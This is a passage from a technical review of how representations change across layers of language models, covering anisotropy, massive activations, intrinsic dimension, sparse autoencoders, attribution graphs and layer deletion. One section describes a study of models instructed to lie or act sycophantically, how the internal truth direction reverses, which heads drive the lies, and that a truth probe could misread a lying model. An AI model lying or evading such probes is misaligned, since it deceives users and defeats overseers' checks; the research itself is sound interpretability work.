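Timkey and van Schijndel (2021, *All Bark and No Bite*) measured how much each vector entry contributes to the average cosine similarity between random words in GPT-2, BERT and two relatives of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 entries accounted for about 97 percent of the average. In XLNet's second-to-last layer, a single entry accounted for more than 99 percent. One entry in XLNet's last layer had an average value of 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. The narrow cone therefore lies along a few axes, and the vectors may be well spread out in the rest of the space.

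These entries also largely determine which words appear similar by cosine, yet they can have little effect on a model's predictions. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one entry from the vectors at BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained only 4.6 percent of the variation in the original ones. But setting the dominant entries to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the model's predictions.

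A simple correction is to standardise the vectors by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity in almost every layer, except the early layers of BERT. The later layers then matched human judgements at least as well as the middle ones. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's vectors over hundreds of sentences, so this result concerns a word's general meaning rather than its meaning in a particular context.

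Ethayarajh subtracted each layer's anisotropy, which removes the dominant entries' effect on the average cosine but not on how cosines vary. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's analyses without these entries and found the results extremely sensitive to them. The claim that vectors become more context-specific with depth therefore needs support from other methods. Voita and colleagues' clustering experiment provides some support for left-to-right models, but less for masked models, which recover each token's identity near the top layer.

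### Embeddings from the middle layers

Programs that search or group texts by meaning often represent each text as a single vector, called a text embedding. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared embeddings from every layer of several models on 32 tasks. The models included BERT, the left-to-right models Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, which processes text through a running state instead of attention. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last layer, which might seem the natural choice. The average gains ranged from 2 to 16 percent, and the best layer was often near the middle.

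Skean and colleagues measured the entropy of the token vectors within a text. In Pythia-410M, it dropped sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. It changed less across the layers of BERT, where it stayed high, and Mamba. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models and deepened during training. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports a similar high-low-high pattern in Qwen3-4B. In Llama 3.1 8B, entropy fell sharply after the first layer and then rose to a peak around layer 27 of 32.

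Skean and colleagues argue that training a model to predict the next token makes it filter out detail in its middle layers, leaving a cleaner summary of the text. By their account, BERT has less need to discard detail because it can use the whole text at once. They found supporting evidence in image models. A model trained to predict the next image patch had an entropy dip and performed best in its middle layers, while four models with other training objectives kept improving up to the last layer.

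Their language results are weaker evidence that compression makes the middle layers better. BERT's middle layers also outperformed its last one, without a comparable dip in entropy. In Pythia-410M, layers with lower entropy did tend to score higher, but within a single model, almost any quantity that rises or falls in the middle layers would correlate with the scores. The paper's theory also links more robust representations to higher entropy across texts, not lower.

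In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) examined a different kind of change in 31 models on 30 embedding tasks. For each layer, they found the main directions in which the embeddings of different texts vary, then measured how these directions rotate from one layer to the next. Curvature is high where the path of this rotation turns sharply. They also measured how many of each text's nearest neighbours stay the same between adjacent layers.

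| Type of model | Number of models | Relative depth of peak curvature | Neighbours kept, late minus early layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding models with two-way attention | 13 | 0.56 | +0.015 |
| Embedding models built on left-to-right models | 12 | 0.89 | +0.144 |
| Left-to-right models without embedding training | 6 | 0.78 | +0.121 |

These results support Skean and colleagues' view that different types of model change differently with depth. But the main directions turn most sharply near the middle layers in models with two-way attention, and well after the middle in left-to-right models. This doesn't rule out compression in the middle layers of left-to-right models, because the main directions can rotate without becoming fewer. Jiang and colleagues also compared embeddings of different texts after subtracting the average embedding, whereas Skean and colleagues measured the spread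 of tokens within a text.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested the compression account more directly. They used sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. An invented example is "The dog chased the cat", "The cat fled from the dog" and "The cat chased the dog". A layer passes if its representations of the first two sentences are closer to each other than either is to the third. With averaged token vectors, the pass rate often dipped in the middle layers and recovered in later ones. Token identity was also hardest to read from the middle layers, so they had not simply replaced information about words with information about meaning.

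Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also dipped at a relative depth of about 0.4 to 0.6, close to the entropy minimum. Clustering and reranking scores did not. Most models did best in their last few layers, though not always in the very last, so the layers with the lowest entropy are not always the best source of embeddings. An embedding model converted from Gemma 3 to use two-way attention had a similar dip in quality although its entropy stayed roughly constant, so low entropy is not necessary for a dip.

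### One very long vector

Much of the entropy dip comes from the first token, which is often a special symbol that marks the beginning of the text. In the middle layers of many left-to-right models, a few entries in this token's vector become enormous. Researchers call these entries massive activations.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) tracked this vector through six models, including Pythia, Llama 3 and Qwen2. At the layers where its length jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, the entropy of the text's token vectors fell sharply. Layer-to-layer changes in length and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9 across the models.

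They also proved that a sufficiently long vector must cause such a collapse. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector, and $R$ the total squared length of all the others. The largest principal direction then has a share of at least

$$p_1\ge\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. Even with $\alpha=0$, this share approaches 1 as $M$ grows.

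Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose vectors are all at right angles to one another. The first vector has length 100, and the other 99 have length 1. The first direction's share is 10,000/10,099, or about 0.99, which gives an entropy of 0.10 and about 1.1 effective directions. Without the first token, the entropy would be 4.6, with 99 effective directions. The low entropy of the full set doesn't mean the other 99 tokens have become more alike or lost detail.

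An ablation confirmed that the first token's long vector causes the dip in entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's feed-forward step adds to that token in Llama 3 8B. The long vector never formed, and normalised entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In some models, such as Pythia-410M, the long vector forms in several stages, and the dip disappeared only when the researchers removed all of them. Gemma 7B creates the same imbalance in length by shrinking the other tokens' vectors.

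The first token also becomes an attention sink, which means that many attention heads give it a large weight although it has little relevant content. A head's weights must sum to one, so it has to attend to something even when no token is useful. The first token's value vector is close to zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. In Llama 3 8B, the first token was a sink for at least 85 percent of heads before the ablation and for none afterwards. Massive activations are less closely linked to sinks than to entropy, since in some models the sinks remained after entropy had recovered. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) proposes that sinks form because normalisation turns the long vectors into nearly constant inputs that attention heads can rely on. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), massive activations arise abruptly within a single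 layer and make representations less diverse in later layers.

A long first vector would also explain why Skean and colleagues found the sharp entropy drop in the residual stream but only mild compression in the vectors before each addition. Normalisation before each attention or feed-forward step gives all the vectors a similar length, so the inputs to these steps are much more varied than one would expect from the entropy of the residual stream.

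BERT normalises after each addition, so no vector in its residual stream can remain thousands of times longer than the rest. This could explain its steadier entropy even if it needs to discard just as much detail. The direction of attention may matter as well, because the first token in a left-to-right model can't draw on later tokens. If every text begins with the same special symbol, that symbol's vector is the same in every text, which makes it a convenient place to store a constant. But Skean and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama 3 with two-way attention, and one had higher entropy than the original while the other had lower entropy.

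Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nevertheless think that compression is useful. They divide a left-to-right model into an early phase that mixes information between tokens, a compressed phase from about 20 to 85 percent of the way up, and a final phase that refines the prediction. In their tests on 32 embedding tasks, scores peaked 25 to 75 percent of the way up, within the compressed phase, and were 10 to 20 percent higher there than in early or late layers. However, the ablation measured entropy and attention, not embedding quality, so it doesn't show that compression improves embeddings. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) offers some evidence that prediction doesn't require the collapse. A model with narrower middle layers avoided the near-zero entropy of a constant-width model and gave the correct next token a higher probability through much of its depth.

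A simpler explanation for the middle layers' advantage is that the top layers have to turn their vectors into predictions of particular tokens. This applies to BERT too, and it fits another result from Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who tested each layer on multiple-choice questions with a trained linear probe and with the logit lens. The probe did best at relative depths of 0.25 to 0.75. In the larger models, logit-lens accuracy stayed roughly flat until about halfway up and then rose. Information relevant to the answer was thus easiest to extract well before the model's own output step could use it.

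Part of the top layers' disadvantage may also come from how embeddings are scored. Of Skean and colleagues' 32 tasks, only the ten classification tasks involve training a classifier, which can learn to ignore unusually large entries. The other 22 depend on distances or similarities between embeddings, which a few such entries can dominate. Timkey and van Schijndel's correction might therefore reduce the disadvantage, although they tested it only on single words in older models.

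The first token can distort embeddings in a similar way. If an average over tokens includes its long vector, embeddings of different texts will look nearly identical before any correction. This might contribute to the mid-depth dip that Rizwan and colleagues found with averaged vectors but not with the last token alone. The distortion can't easily explain the dip in the model whose entropy stayed constant.

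The studies disagree about which layer is best, even though they use the same collection of embedding tasks. Skean et al. and Queipo-de-Llano et al. favour the middle layers, while Rizwan et al., who tested newer models and some trained specifically for embeddings, found the highest scores closer to the last layer. They agree only that the last layer is often not the best. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* reports that useful information rises and falls across layers and that simply combining layers doesn't recover it, so it recommends selecting layers for each task.

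### A peak in intrinsic dimension

The middle layers look very different when measured by intrinsic dimension. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani and colleagues (2023) found that intrinsic dimension rose and then fell with depth in transformers trained to generate images. It peaked at about 25 in the smallest model, 28 in the medium one and 32 in the largest.

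In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found a similar peak in five left-to-right language models with 32 layers each. They gave the models 20-token sequences from books, Wikipedia and other text, and represented each sequence by its last token's vector. They estimated the dimension from 10,000 sequences at a time with a generalised version of TwoNN, which compares more distant neighbours to reduce the effect of noise. The vectors had 4,096 entries, but their intrinsic dimension was in the tens. In Llama 3 8B, Pythia-6.9B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23.

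The peak in intrinsic dimension depends on training and meaningful input. It was absent from untrained models and grew during Pythia's training. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens in the texts, intrinsic dimension stayed low at every layer. Shuffling preserves how often each token occurs, so a varied vocabulary alone can't produce the peak.

Cheng and colleagues call these layers an abstraction phase, based on probing results. Probes became less accurate at predicting sentence length around the start of the peak. Within the peak, classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments reached their best or nearly best accuracy, as did probes for swapped words, swapped clauses and words that don't fit the sentence, three of the tasks that Jawahar and colleagues used with BERT. In OPT, both the peak and these changes came later. Accuracy mostly stayed high after the peak, so the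 end of the peak does not mark a loss of linguistic information.

The peak layers of different models also arranged the same texts similarly. Models whose peak began earlier tended to predict the next token better (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and prediction error). This correlation comes from 15 data points across five models, so a single late-peaking model such as OPT could account for much of it. Cheng and colleagues did not manipulate a layer's dimension and leave open whether high dimension helps a model process language or only accompanies that processing.

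Cheng and colleagues also disagree with Valeriani and colleagues, who placed the emergence of meaning in the lower-dimensional layers after the peak. The difference may come from their methods. Valeriani and colleagues averaged each input's token vectors and tested for meaning with nearest neighbours, while Cheng and colleagues trained probes on last-token vectors.

### A dip and a peak in the same layers

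Entropy and intrinsic dimension move in opposite directions partly because the studies measured them on different sets of vectors. Skean et al. and Queipo-de-Llano et al. measured entropy over all the tokens in one text, including the first. Cheng et al. measured intrinsic dimension over the last tokens of thousands of texts, so their data did not include the long first-token vector.

The two measures could still give different results on the same vectors. Entropy depends on squared length, so one vector can outweigh thousands of others. TwoNN depends on the distances between close neighbours, and each vector contributes one term to the sum. Adding a single distant point to a cloud of 10,000 vectors would sharply lower the entropy but barely change the estimated dimension, because nearly all the other terms would stay the same.

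Both effects occur in Llama 3 8B and Pythia-6.9B, which both Queipo-de-Llano et al. and Cheng et al. studied. The peak in intrinsic dimension covers relative depths of about 0.2 to 0.6, inside the range where the long vector keeps entropy low. The peak nearly vanishes when the text is scrambled, but the long vector appears at the same layer of a given model whether the text is prose, code or mathematics.

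## Following one concept from layer to layer

Two layers can get a near-perfect similarity score even if a concept has disappeared between them. Suppose that a layer's vectors vary equally along 100 independent directions, one of which separates river banks from financial banks. If the next layer keeps the other 99 and replaces this one with something unrelated, the linear CKA between the two layers is 99/100, or 0.99. CKA also ignores rotation, so it would be 1 if the next layer rotated all 100 directions together. To learn what happened to the distinction between the two kinds of bank, researchers have to follow that one direction.

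### Concepts as directions

If a model represents a concept as a direction, the concept's presence adds a multiple of one particular vector to the representation. The linear representation hypothesis applies this idea to the whole representation:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i z_if_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction for one concept, which researchers call a feature, $z_i$ is how strongly the feature is present, and $b$ is a constant. For any token, only a few of the $z_i$ are above zero. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is linear, from a weak one, in which most are. In both, the features far outnumber the entries in a vector, so their directions can't all be at right angles to each other.

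With labelled examples, researchers can estimate a direction by subtracting one average vector from another, as Haim and McNamee did for months. A sparse autoencoder finds thousands of directions without labels. It is a small network with one very wide hidden layer, and it learns to rebuild a vector from as few active hidden units as possible:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

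The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions. People or another language model label each feature after reading the passages that activate it most.

Sparse descriptions fit some layers better than others. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) applied a similar method to four small BERT models. Sparsity was highest in the input embeddings, fell with depth, and rose again in the last layers. The paper suggests that the model detects more features in deeper layers, then keeps only those needed for its prediction.

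### Matching features between layers

Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so feature 500 at layer 5 has no connection with feature 500 at layer 6. They then have to work out which features correspond.

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 Small and correlated the activity of every feature with that of every feature in the next layer. They treated two features as the same if their correlation was at least 0.95. By this measure, a feature for panic and anxiety persisted through the first six layers. But at each layer, more than half of the features had no match in the layer before or after, rising to 80 percent in the later layers.

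Some new features looked like combinations of old ones. When a layer 2 feature for Estonia was active, two layer 1 features were almost always active too, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Other features became more specialised. One at layer 2 responded to "evidence" in law, economics and science, while a related feature at layer 4 responded mainly to evidence in court.

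The turnover figures depend heavily on the threshold of 0.95. An experimenter chose it by reading GPT-3.5's descriptions of pairs of features and judging whether the two features meant the same thing, but some of the descriptions were wrong. A feature that changes slightly can fall below the threshold and be counted as one feature disappearing and a new one appearing.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched features by their weights instead of their activity. They looked for the one-to-one pairing that minimised the total squared difference between the weights of two autoencoders, after adjusting for vectors growing larger in deeper layers. They tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers, where matched features kept similar meanings for about five layers, according to an evaluation by a language model.

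Before layer 10, they found almost no pairs with the same meaning. The matching is probably at fault, since the autoencoders for the lower layers differed greatly in how many features they activated per token (an average of 141 at layer 2 and 59 at layer 3). Choosing autoencoders with more similar averages improved the results. The panic feature in GPT-2 also shows that features can persist through the lowest layers.

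Laptev and colleagues traced features in the same Gemma model back to their sources. For each feature in a layer's output, they found the feature with the most similar direction in each of three places: the previous layer's output, the attention output and the feed-forward output. They then checked which of these matches were active on the same token. A feature whose only active match was in the previous layer had probably carried over from it, while one whose only active match was in the feed-forward output was probably new.

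Many features in layers 0 to 5 had no clear source. The mix of sources was fairly stable from layer 6 to layer 15. After that, the share of features carried over from the previous layer rose, while the share from the feed-forward step rose briefly at layer 18 and then fell. Removing a feature's closest match from the previous layer switched the feature off much more reliably than removing one chosen at random from the five closest matches. This is evidence that the matches reflect a causal connection.

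Gemma's later layers therefore seem to add few features, while GPT-2's seem to replace most of theirs. The models may differ, but the studies also used different tests. Laptev and colleagues required only that a feature's closest match be active at the same time, a much weaker requirement than a correlation of 0.95 over millions of tokens. A feature that gradually changes its meaning could pass their test at every layer but fail the correlation test.

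The features that persist most strongly may be among the simplest. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared the descriptions of features matched across layers. The average similarity was 0.682 for the most persistent pairs and 0.157 for the least persistent. The most persistent pairs were overwhelmingly single-token features, such as those for the names "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott". Counts of persistent features may therefore reflect word identity more than abstract concepts.

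Another way to avoid matching is to train one autoencoder on the vectors from every layer, as Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) did in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They expected features to switch on at one layer and stay on, because neighbouring layers have similar vectors. Over 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but for a single token a feature was usually active at only one layer, and that layer could differ from token to token. In Pythia models, the variance of a feature's layer number for one token was about 1 to 10 percent of its variance over all tokens.

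Even so, a concept may last for more than one layer. The autoencoder kept only the 32 strongest features for each vector, so a feature could drop off the list while still being present in the vector. The method also requires a feature to have the same direction at every layer. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for changes in direction with the tuned lens and got broadly similar results, but the lens applies one translation to all the features of a layer, so it can't follow features whose directions change in different ways.

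### Features that change direction

A crosscoder allows the direction to change. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained a single set of features on all layers at once but gave each feature a separate direction at each layer. The feature activities $z$ and the rebuilt vectors are

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_{\text{enc}}^l h_l+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat h_l=W_{\text{dec}}^l z+b_{\text{dec}}^l$$

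and training minimises

$$\sum_l\lVert h_l-\hat h_l\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i\sum_l\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^l\rVert$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the vectors. The second penalises feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The vector $W_{\text{dec},i}^l$ gives the direction of feature $i$ at layer $l$, and its length shows how strongly the feature is present there. Two layers share a feature if it is active on the same inputs in both, even if its direction differs between them.

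In an 18-layer model, most features were strongest at one layer and weaker at the layers above and below. Some faded suddenly, but many faded gradually and had substantial strength at most or all layers. The features' directions were far more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted considerably, even where the feature was strong. A few features lasted through the whole model while their directions changed rapidly. The residual stream alone would carry a vector forward unchanged, so the model must be doing more than passing these features along.

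*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes a feature that persists across layers from one that several layers build together. A feature's strength could rise gradually in either case, because later layers might amplify a feature that a single layer created.

The number of layers a feature appears to span also depends on how researchers train the crosscoder. Under the penalty above, one feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers incurs the same penalty as four separate features that each write such a vector to one layer. The penalty therefore doesn't favour merging them, although merging frees up features for other uses. *fmxcoders* (2026) argues that standard crosscoders fail to learn features that truly span layers, partly because their design doesn't link the weights for different layers. It proposes a version with shared weights that also hides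 random layers during training, and this version's features span more layers. But hiding layers penalises features that depend on a single layer, so part of the increase comes from the training method.

Lindsey and colleagues used a related method to study a single feed-forward step. Some features existed only in its input, some only in its output, and some in both. The new output features were often more abstract than the input features that produced them. One responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and combined input features for individual words like these. Concepts can therefore become more general, as well as more specialised, in deeper layers.

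### From Dallas to Austin

A crosscoder shows where a feature is present, but not what it causes. Cross-layer transcoders are better suited to that question because they imitate the model's feed-forward steps. In the design that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

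$$a^l=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^l x^l),\qquad \hat y^l=\sum_{k=1}^{l}W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to l}a^k$$

Here $x^l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$, $a^k$ contains the feature activities at layer $k$, and $\hat y^l$ is the estimated feed-forward output. JumpReLU sets activities below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises the error in $\hat y^l$, summed over layers, plus a penalty on feature activity.

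*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) notes that separate transcoders for each layer would tend to relearn the same persistent feature, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent it once. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined public cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Features that did not correspond to a single neuron generally sent more than 80 percent of their output, measured by vector length, to later layers. This doesn't prove that the features themselves persist into those layers, because the transcoder can skip steps that the model takes. If a concept at layer 3 reliably triggers a computation at layer 8, the transcoder can write the result directly from layer 3.

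When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward steps of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original in 50 percent of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. To study a particular prompt, they add back the transcoder's errors and keep the original attention weights, so that the output exactly matches the original model's. They can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one and show the results in a diagram called an attribution graph.

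In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made such a graph for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers grouped features with similar meanings and found two main paths. In one, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas". In the other, features for "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. Both paths led to features that promote "Austin".

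A feature in the graph can influence only features at higher layers, so the "Dallas" features must lie below the "Texas" features they activate, and those must lie below the "Austin" features they support. However, a group can contain features from several layers, so the graph shows the order of the steps without assigning each step to one layer. Some of the influence bypassed "Texas" and went more directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", perhaps because the two city names often occur together.

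The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened those for "Texas" and "Austin" but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left "Texas" largely intact. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model answer with something other than a capital.

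The most informative experiment replaced the middle step, "Texas", with "California". The researchers got the "California" features by changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt. They then returned to the original prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Since the prompt still mentioned Dallas, a memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin" can't explain this answer. Haiku must be able to use its representation of the state to choose the capital. Similar swaps worked with places that weren't US states, but some needed stronger changes.

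The experiment doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through "Texas" and how much through the shortcut. The researchers say that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. The method treats attention weights as given, so it can't explain why the model moved information from one word to another. The experiment is good evidence of two-step reasoning in one case, but how often models use their depth this way remains disputed.

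### When true and false trade places

A concept's direction can also depend on the model's instructions. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave models true and false statements and told them either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they calculated a factuality direction at every layer by subtracting the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones. They measured the cosine $c_l$ between the directions for the two instructions at layer $l$.

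In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the honest and lying directions were nearly parallel once the model had begun to separate true statements from false ones. From about layer 9, the lying direction turned away from the honest one, passing through a right angle and ending up almost opposite to it. Each comparison uses two directions from the same layer, so drift that affects both equally doesn't change the angle between them.

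To summarise the turn in one number, they took the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the model, $E$, to any layer in the second half, $L$:

$$r=\max_{i\in E,\,j\in L}(c_i-c_j)$$

The score runs from 0 for no rotation to 2 for a complete reversal. Tests with 156 ways of telling the model to lie showed that the pattern did not depend on a particular wording.

They repeated the analysis on three other tasks. In the spatial task, Alice and Bob face each other across a table, with a plant on Alice's left. The task is to identify whether the plant is on the left or right from Alice's point of view or from Bob's, and the relevant direction separates left from right. In the sycophancy task, the model has to agree with a user's false opinion. The hallucination task compares questions that the model usually answers correctly with ones it usually gets wrong, without instructing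 it to change its answer. The results table covers trials in which the model followed its instructions.

| Task | Prompt variants | Average $r$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.45 | < 0.0001 |
| Spatial perspective | 20 | 1.40 | < 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.16 | 0.63 |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

The p-values come from shuffling the labels, such as true and false, 10,000 times and recalculating $r$ each time. The results for lying and spatial perspective are clear, but the other two fit the researchers' account less well. The researchers report rotation for sycophancy, even though shuffled labels often produced a score at least as high. The score for hallucination was statistically significant, but they report no consistent rotation.

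Their case for treating hallucination differently rests mainly on other evidence. When the model didn't know the answer, true and false statements were harder to separate, and their vectors formed curves instead of two clusters along a line. In that case, a single factuality direction and its rotation mean little. Random variation can also push $r$ well above zero, because $r$ is based on the largest drop among many pairs of layers.

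Some reversal near the output is unavoidable when a model lies. The factuality direction depends on whether a statement is true, but a lying model has to answer "False" to a true statement, so its top-layer vector for that statement must resemble an honest model's vector for a false one. The same applies to left and right in the spatial task. The agreement between the directions at lower layers is more surprising. It suggests that the model first represents whether the statement is true and only later turns this into the answer it has to give. A probe for truth trained on honest answers at a late layer could give reversed results when the model lies.

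Yang and colleagues also followed individual trials through the layers. A simple classifier trained on these paths distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie with 90 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Its accuracy was 77 percent on instructions whose wording was not in its training data. The directions also rotated when the model had a reason to lie, such as when playing a salesperson, but was not instructed to.

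To find out which parts of the model produce the lies, the researchers replaced the outputs of attention heads in honest runs with their average outputs from lying runs. Most heads had little effect on their own, and the most influential were concentrated in layers 13 to 15. Replacing a handful of the top heads together reproduced most of the change in the model's answers, and replacing more of them rotated the factuality direction further. Replacing the same number of random heads had almost no effect on the answers or the direction.

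These results show that the same heads contribute to both the lie and the rotation. The researchers stress that this doesn't show that the rotation causes the lie, since both may have a common cause. The late part of the rotation could even result from the changed answer. A direct test would have to prevent the rotation while leaving those heads alone, then check whether the model still lies.

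## Removing and reordering layers

Probes and lenses can show what a layer contains, but a model might predict just as well without that layer. To test this, researchers delete or move a layer, then run the rest of the model as usual.

The residual stream makes this simple to do. If $g_1(h)$ is everything that one layer adds to a vector $h$, and $g_2$ does the same for the next layer, the two layers together turn $h$ into

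$$h+g_1(h)+g_2\big(h+g_1(h)\big)$$

Deleting the first layer leaves $h+g_2(h)$, and swapping the two layers gives $h+g_2(h)+g_1(h+g_2(h))$. Researchers can also skip a layer for only some tokens, to see whether later tokens depend on what that layer computes for them.

Deleting the first of two layers, or swapping the two, gives the second layer $h$ instead of $h+g_1(h)$, an input unlike those it received in training. If the model then fails, it may have lost something the first layer computed, or the second layer may be mishandling an unfamiliar input. A small effect is also ambiguous, because later layers sometimes correct errors made by earlier ones.

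### How much a model can lose

Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models (*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, 2024, revised June 2025). Without retraining, the models kept the same top prediction 72 to 95 percent of the time. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one. We would expect this from the formulas above if neither layer depends much on what the other adds, since their order then makes little difference.

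Deleting or moving the first layer, however, ruined every model's predictions, spreading the probability over many tokens. Lad and colleagues infer that this layer extends the embedding by turning each token's vector into a form that later layers can process. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in some models, but GPT-2's predictions stayed mostly the same.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, altered stretches of middle layers in Llama 2 and BERT-large. Performance fell more when these layers ran in reverse than in a random order, more still when they all received the same input and their outputs were averaged, and even more when they were left out. Replacing every middle layer with a copy of the central one was by far the worst change.

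The middle layers can therefore use each other's output, but they don't all do the same thing. If they formed a strict pipeline, reversing them should do more damage than it does. The main BERT results are weaker evidence, because the standard test includes fine-tuning, which let BERT adapt to the new arrangement.

Layer order mattered most for mathematics and abstract reasoning. When the middle layers of Llama 2 ran in parallel, scores on most tests declined gradually, but scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell more steeply.

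### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues also compared layers with CKA and found blocks of neighbouring layers with similar representations. They propose that left-to-right models process text in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Joining word pieces and names into units | Attention to nearby tokens, damage from losing the first layer |
| Feature engineering | Building features such as word sense | Probes that do best at mid-depth |
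| Prediction ensembling | Turning features into likely next tokens | Prediction neurons |
| Residual sharpening | Removing unlikely tokens | Suppression neurons, effect of repeating late layers |

The blocks found with CKA fit the deletion results, since removing one layer from a run of similar ones should change little. But CKA doesn't show what each block does, or that there are four stages.

In the early layers, attention heads give much of their weight to the few preceding tokens, and this share falls with depth. One early head in Pythia 2.8B connects the pieces of long words such as "refurbishments", with the last piece attending most strongly to the first. Csordás and colleagues object that lower attention to the five preceding tokens may only mean that later heads draw on more distant tokens or a wider range of them. Deleting the first layer shows that the model depends on it, but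 not whether this is because the layer joins word pieces.

For the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions. They conclude that the features exist before the model uses them to predict a token. The peak may not be in the middle for every model or method, since Ma and colleagues compared vectors and found it in a much lower layer of Llama-3.1-8B and in the last layer of GPT-2 XL.

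The third and fourth stages depend on two types of hidden unit in the feed-forward steps, which the researchers identified using the unembedding matrix. A prediction neuron strongly promotes a few tokens and has little effect on the rest, while a suppression neuron strongly demotes a few. Across 16 models, prediction neurons began to appear around the middle layer and were most common about 85 percent of the way through the layers. Logit lens predictions approached the model's final prediction fastest in the layers where the number of prediction neurons was rising.

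Lad and colleagues also tested whether such neurons work together. In GPT-2 XL, a probe that combined several prediction neurons detected whether the next token would end in "-ing" better than any single neuron did, and sometimes better than the model's own prediction. However, the probe learns its own weights, so it doesn't show that the model combines these neurons the same way.

Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons in the last few layers, where predictions generally become more confident. When Lad and colleagues ran a block of five layers twice, predictions became more confident if the block came from the second half of the model. Repeating layers at 80 to 90 percent of the model's depth also improved scores on standard tests. These experiments repeated whole layers, so they don't isolate the effect of suppression neurons.

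In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to questions about family relationships and found that predictions became more certain, then less certain in the final layers. This late drop in certainty may improve the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

Lad and colleagues' own experiments provide only correlational evidence for the second and third stages. Interventions provide some support for the first and fourth stages, but they changed whole layers instead of the proposed mechanisms. Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries are approximate, that stages can overlap within a layer and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

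### Whether later layers build on earlier ones

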